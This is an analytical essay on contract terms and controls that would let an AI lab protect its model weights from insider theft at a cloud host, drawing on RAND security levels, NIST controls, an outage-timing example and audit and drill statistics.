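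RAND's caps on insider access at SL3 allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output, 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Even 100 is a small fraction of the 2,000 to 3,000 people Habryka estimated would count as insiders in the broad sense.

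Thiergart and colleagues go further by banning interactive coding from the enclosed systems that use the weights directly. They also require two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that house those systems, and a continuous escort for vendors. These rules are for a network with no outside connections, which a lab would use for research and internal work, so a service with paying customers could adopt only some of them. SL5 is also still a goal. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

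Government bodies have published less that a lab could copy into a contract. NIST plans "overlays" that adapt its SP 800-53 controls to AI. An overlay for developers would map those controls to critical parts of a model, but only if resources allow, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's name since October 2026, lists a January outline about predictive AI as its latest draft. NIST has therefore not yet set how many people must approve access to weights.

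An existing NIST control, MA-4(5), is more useful. As reproduced in CSF Tools' *MA-4*, it requires an organisation to have designated people approve each remote maintenance session and to notify others of its date and time. The organisation chooses who approves and who is notified, so a contract could name the lab's staff. Like dual authorization, the control is not in any of NIST's baselines.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the European Union's safety and security guidance for developers of advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Because the guidance is for developers, a lab that follows it would probably still need a contract to bind its cloud host.

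### Seven terms for a contract

The table lists terms a lab could ask for and, for each, the closest thing a host already offers for other data. None of these offers clearly covers weights in a host-run service.

| Term | Main threat it addresses | Main cost | Closest existing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights named as a protected asset | Staff who copy weights without touching customer data | The host must keep an accurate list of copies | AWS's Nitro clause, for content on rented machines |
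| The lab as a required approver | Colluding or careless staff at the host | Slower repairs; lab staff on call day and night | Lockbox and Access Approval, for customers' data |
| No automatic approval | Staff who present a routine fault as urgent | Longer outages if nobody answers | Google's former exemption for some European customers |
| A narrow definition of emergency | Staff who can declare emergencies | Some real emergencies will not qualify | Nitro, which has no emergency route |
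| Prompt notice of break-glass use | An engineer who expects nobody to check | Small, because it delays no repair | Google's record of automatic approvals |
| Logs the host cannot alter alone | Insiders who control the host's logs | The lab must store and check its own copy | Google approvals signed with a customer's outside key |
| A key the lab can withhold | Theft of stored copies; legal demands on the host | Machines cannot load the model if the lab's key system fails | Google's external keys with Key Access Justifications |

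The definition of weights should include backups, saved memory and compressed versions. RAND notes that models still perform decently at four bits per weight, which would shrink the two-terabyte model in the earlier example to 500 gigabytes, so a thief might need only a quarter of the data. Weights are easy to list because they are files, unlike the design knowledge covered by RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. People can reveal some of that knowledge in a brief conversation.

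Each request for access should need approval from both the lab and the host. The request should state the machine, the fault and the commands the engineer needs, and should not include any customer's prompts. If the lab doesn't answer, the host should treat the request as refused. A contract cannot override a court order, so it can only require the host to tell the lab about a legal demand as soon as the law allows.

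If the procedure required approval only for logins, an insider could still reach the weights through a software update. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect, so that several people can see it and object. The lab could receive a copy of each change when the wait begins. Urgent fixes cannot wait a day, but returning to an earlier approved version restores many services without new code.

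The procedure still needs an emergency exception in case the approval system fails. A narrow exception could apply only when customers cannot use the service, replacing the machine has not worked, and the host cannot reach the lab through any agreed channel. A lab that has refused access would not count as unreachable. Someone outside the repair team should confirm these conditions, and the access should end when the service returns.

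Investigations should not qualify as emergencies, although Microsoft's June 2025 wording for Lockbox included them. If someone may have stolen the weights, the lab has good reason to take part in the investigation from the start. NIST's caution about two-person approval concerns immediate threats to public and environmental safety, which an AI service outage will rarely pose. RAND's SL5 is stricter and prohibits staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to debug a critical fault.

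Break-glass use should trigger an automatic alert when the session starts, followed within a day by a report that lists the commands and explains why the engineer needed them.

To keep the log out of the host's sole control, the host's systems could send each entry, as soon as it is written, to storage that the lab controls. Each entry would contain a short fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. At SL4, RAND suggests one-way hardware links to a separate network, which let entries out but no commands back in to edit them. The host would have to remove customers' data from the entries before sending them.

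The key works best if the lab's system releases it only to a machine that passes attestation. RAND's version, also at SL4, uses confidential computing and allows only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's answers. In mid-2024 RAND thought confidential computing might not yet be ready for production use on AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. For example, chip makers' threat models excluded physical attacks. Because the host physically holds the chips, withholding the key protects the weights better against the host's ordinary engineers than against the host company itself.

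### A failure at 02:00

Suppose a host promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. At 02:00 a machine serving the model fails, no other machine can take over its work, and an operator asks to log in.

| Response | Delay | Share of the month's 43 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab approves in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12% | The operator can start work |
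| The lab approves in 30 minutes | 30 minutes | About 70% | The operator can start work |
| Break-glass access | 1 minute | 2% | The operator can start work |
| A replacement loads two terabytes at 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 62% | The service is back |
| A replacement loads two terabytes at 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes | 6% | The service is back |

A 30-minute wait leaves 13 minutes of allowed downtime for the repair and every other failure that month. Two such waits would break the uptime promise even if the repairs took no time. The lab could shorten the wait by keeping an approver awake, but the repair would still take time after approval.

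Break-glass access is quicker, but a dishonest operator who gets in at 02:01 could have a full copy of the weights by 02:28. The lab has those 27 minutes to notice the alert, decide that something is wrong and get the host to cut the connection. A lab that could reliably do this at night could probably also have approved the request in time.

Limiting how much data can leave the machine would make either kind of login much safer. For people who run their own code on weights, RAND gives the example of a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, an operator could send out 1.6 megabytes in a four-hour session, less than a millionth of the model. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such limits work without seriously hampering legitimate use. Repairs seem a fairly easy case, because an operator can read error messages over a very slow connection. The limit would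 have to cover every connection the operator could use, and the model's answers to customers would have to leave by a separate route.

Destroying the machine and replacing it, which is probably the usual repair on Mantle, avoids the login. This is quick only if the host has a fast internal network or a spare machine with the weights already loaded, and spare AI chips are expensive. The lab's key system must also release the key immediately so that the replacement can decrypt the weights.

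Replacing a failed machine destroys evidence about the fault, since restarting the machine clears its memory. The host could instead disconnect it from the network and leave it running. With the lab's approval, an engineer could examine it in the morning, when a few hours' delay no longer affects customers.

The best order is therefore to replace the machine first, ask the lab before anyone examines the old one, and keep break-glass access for the rare case when both replacement and the approval system have failed. In a large service, other machines would usually take over the work, so waiting for the lab would use none of the 43 minutes.

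### Checking that the host complies

At SL3, RAND expects a lab to confirm that any supplier whose staff could reach its sensitive material is as secure as the lab itself. Audit reports are the usual evidence. A narrow definition of an emergency should keep emergency logins rare, so the contract could require the auditor to examine all of them instead of a sample. The auditor could also compare the host's list of weight copies with the copies actually in storage.

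Signed logs let the lab check on the host between audits. On rented machines, the lab can compare the host's log with its own monitoring. If the lab's monitoring recorded a restart at 02:10 and the host's log has no entry for it, the gap needs an explanation. In a host-run service, the lab has no monitoring inside the host's accounts, so it can't confirm that the log was complete, only that nobody has altered it since the host sent it.

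Unannounced drills would test the people who handle access requests. A few senior staff at both companies would agree to a drill in advance, and someone would then submit a plausible request for access to fix a fault that did not exist. RAND similarly recommends giving outside testers an employee's credentials to see how far an insider could get. A drill can also include a break-glass login to measure how long the alert takes to reach the lab.

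A lab needs many drills to show that its approvers rarely let false requests through. If it runs one drill a month for a year and the approvers catch all twelve false requests, the lab can be 95% confident only that they let through less than about 22% of such requests. Approvers who let 22% through would still have about a 5% chance of catching all twelve. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the approvers would have to catch 59 in a row.

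Decoy weights could catch a real thief between drills. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

None of these checks would reliably reveal a copy made through a software change or hardware tampering. Executives who ordered a theft could also tell staff what to show the auditor, and a secrecy order could stop the host from telling the lab about a copy it had handed over.

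### The case against asking the lab

A host could accept most of these terms and still have good reasons to reject the lab as an approver. The outage example shows how much harm a slow answer can do, and the host's customers would blame the host for it.

Approvers may also stop reading requests. If a host ran a model on 5,000 machines and each needed one login a year, the lab would receive about 14 requests a day, nearly all of them genuine. Few people would still be reading carefully after a month, whether they worked for the lab or the host. If replacement dealt with 95% of the failures, the lab would receive about five requests a week, which one person could check properly.

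The approver is also a new target for attackers. Hackers already send tired employees repeated sign-in prompts until somebody accepts one. RAND warns that recruiters can hide whom they work for and fit their story to an employee's beliefs, so an approver might help a thief without realising it. An attacker who stole an approver's account could not open a machine with it alone, because the request has to come from inside the host. But the attacker could see which machines hold the weights, and could prolong an outage by refusing genuine requests.

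These are good arguments against asking the lab about every repair. Restarting or replacing a machine doesn't show the operator any weights, so the lab gains little by approving it. Approval matters more when an operator wants to read the files or memory of a machine that has held weights, or to export a copy. Both should be rare and are usually not urgent once another machine is serving customers, and nobody can undo a resulting theft. A host that refuses to wait for the lab even in these cases could still limit what leaves the machine during a login and alert the lab when the login starts, since neither would delay the repair.
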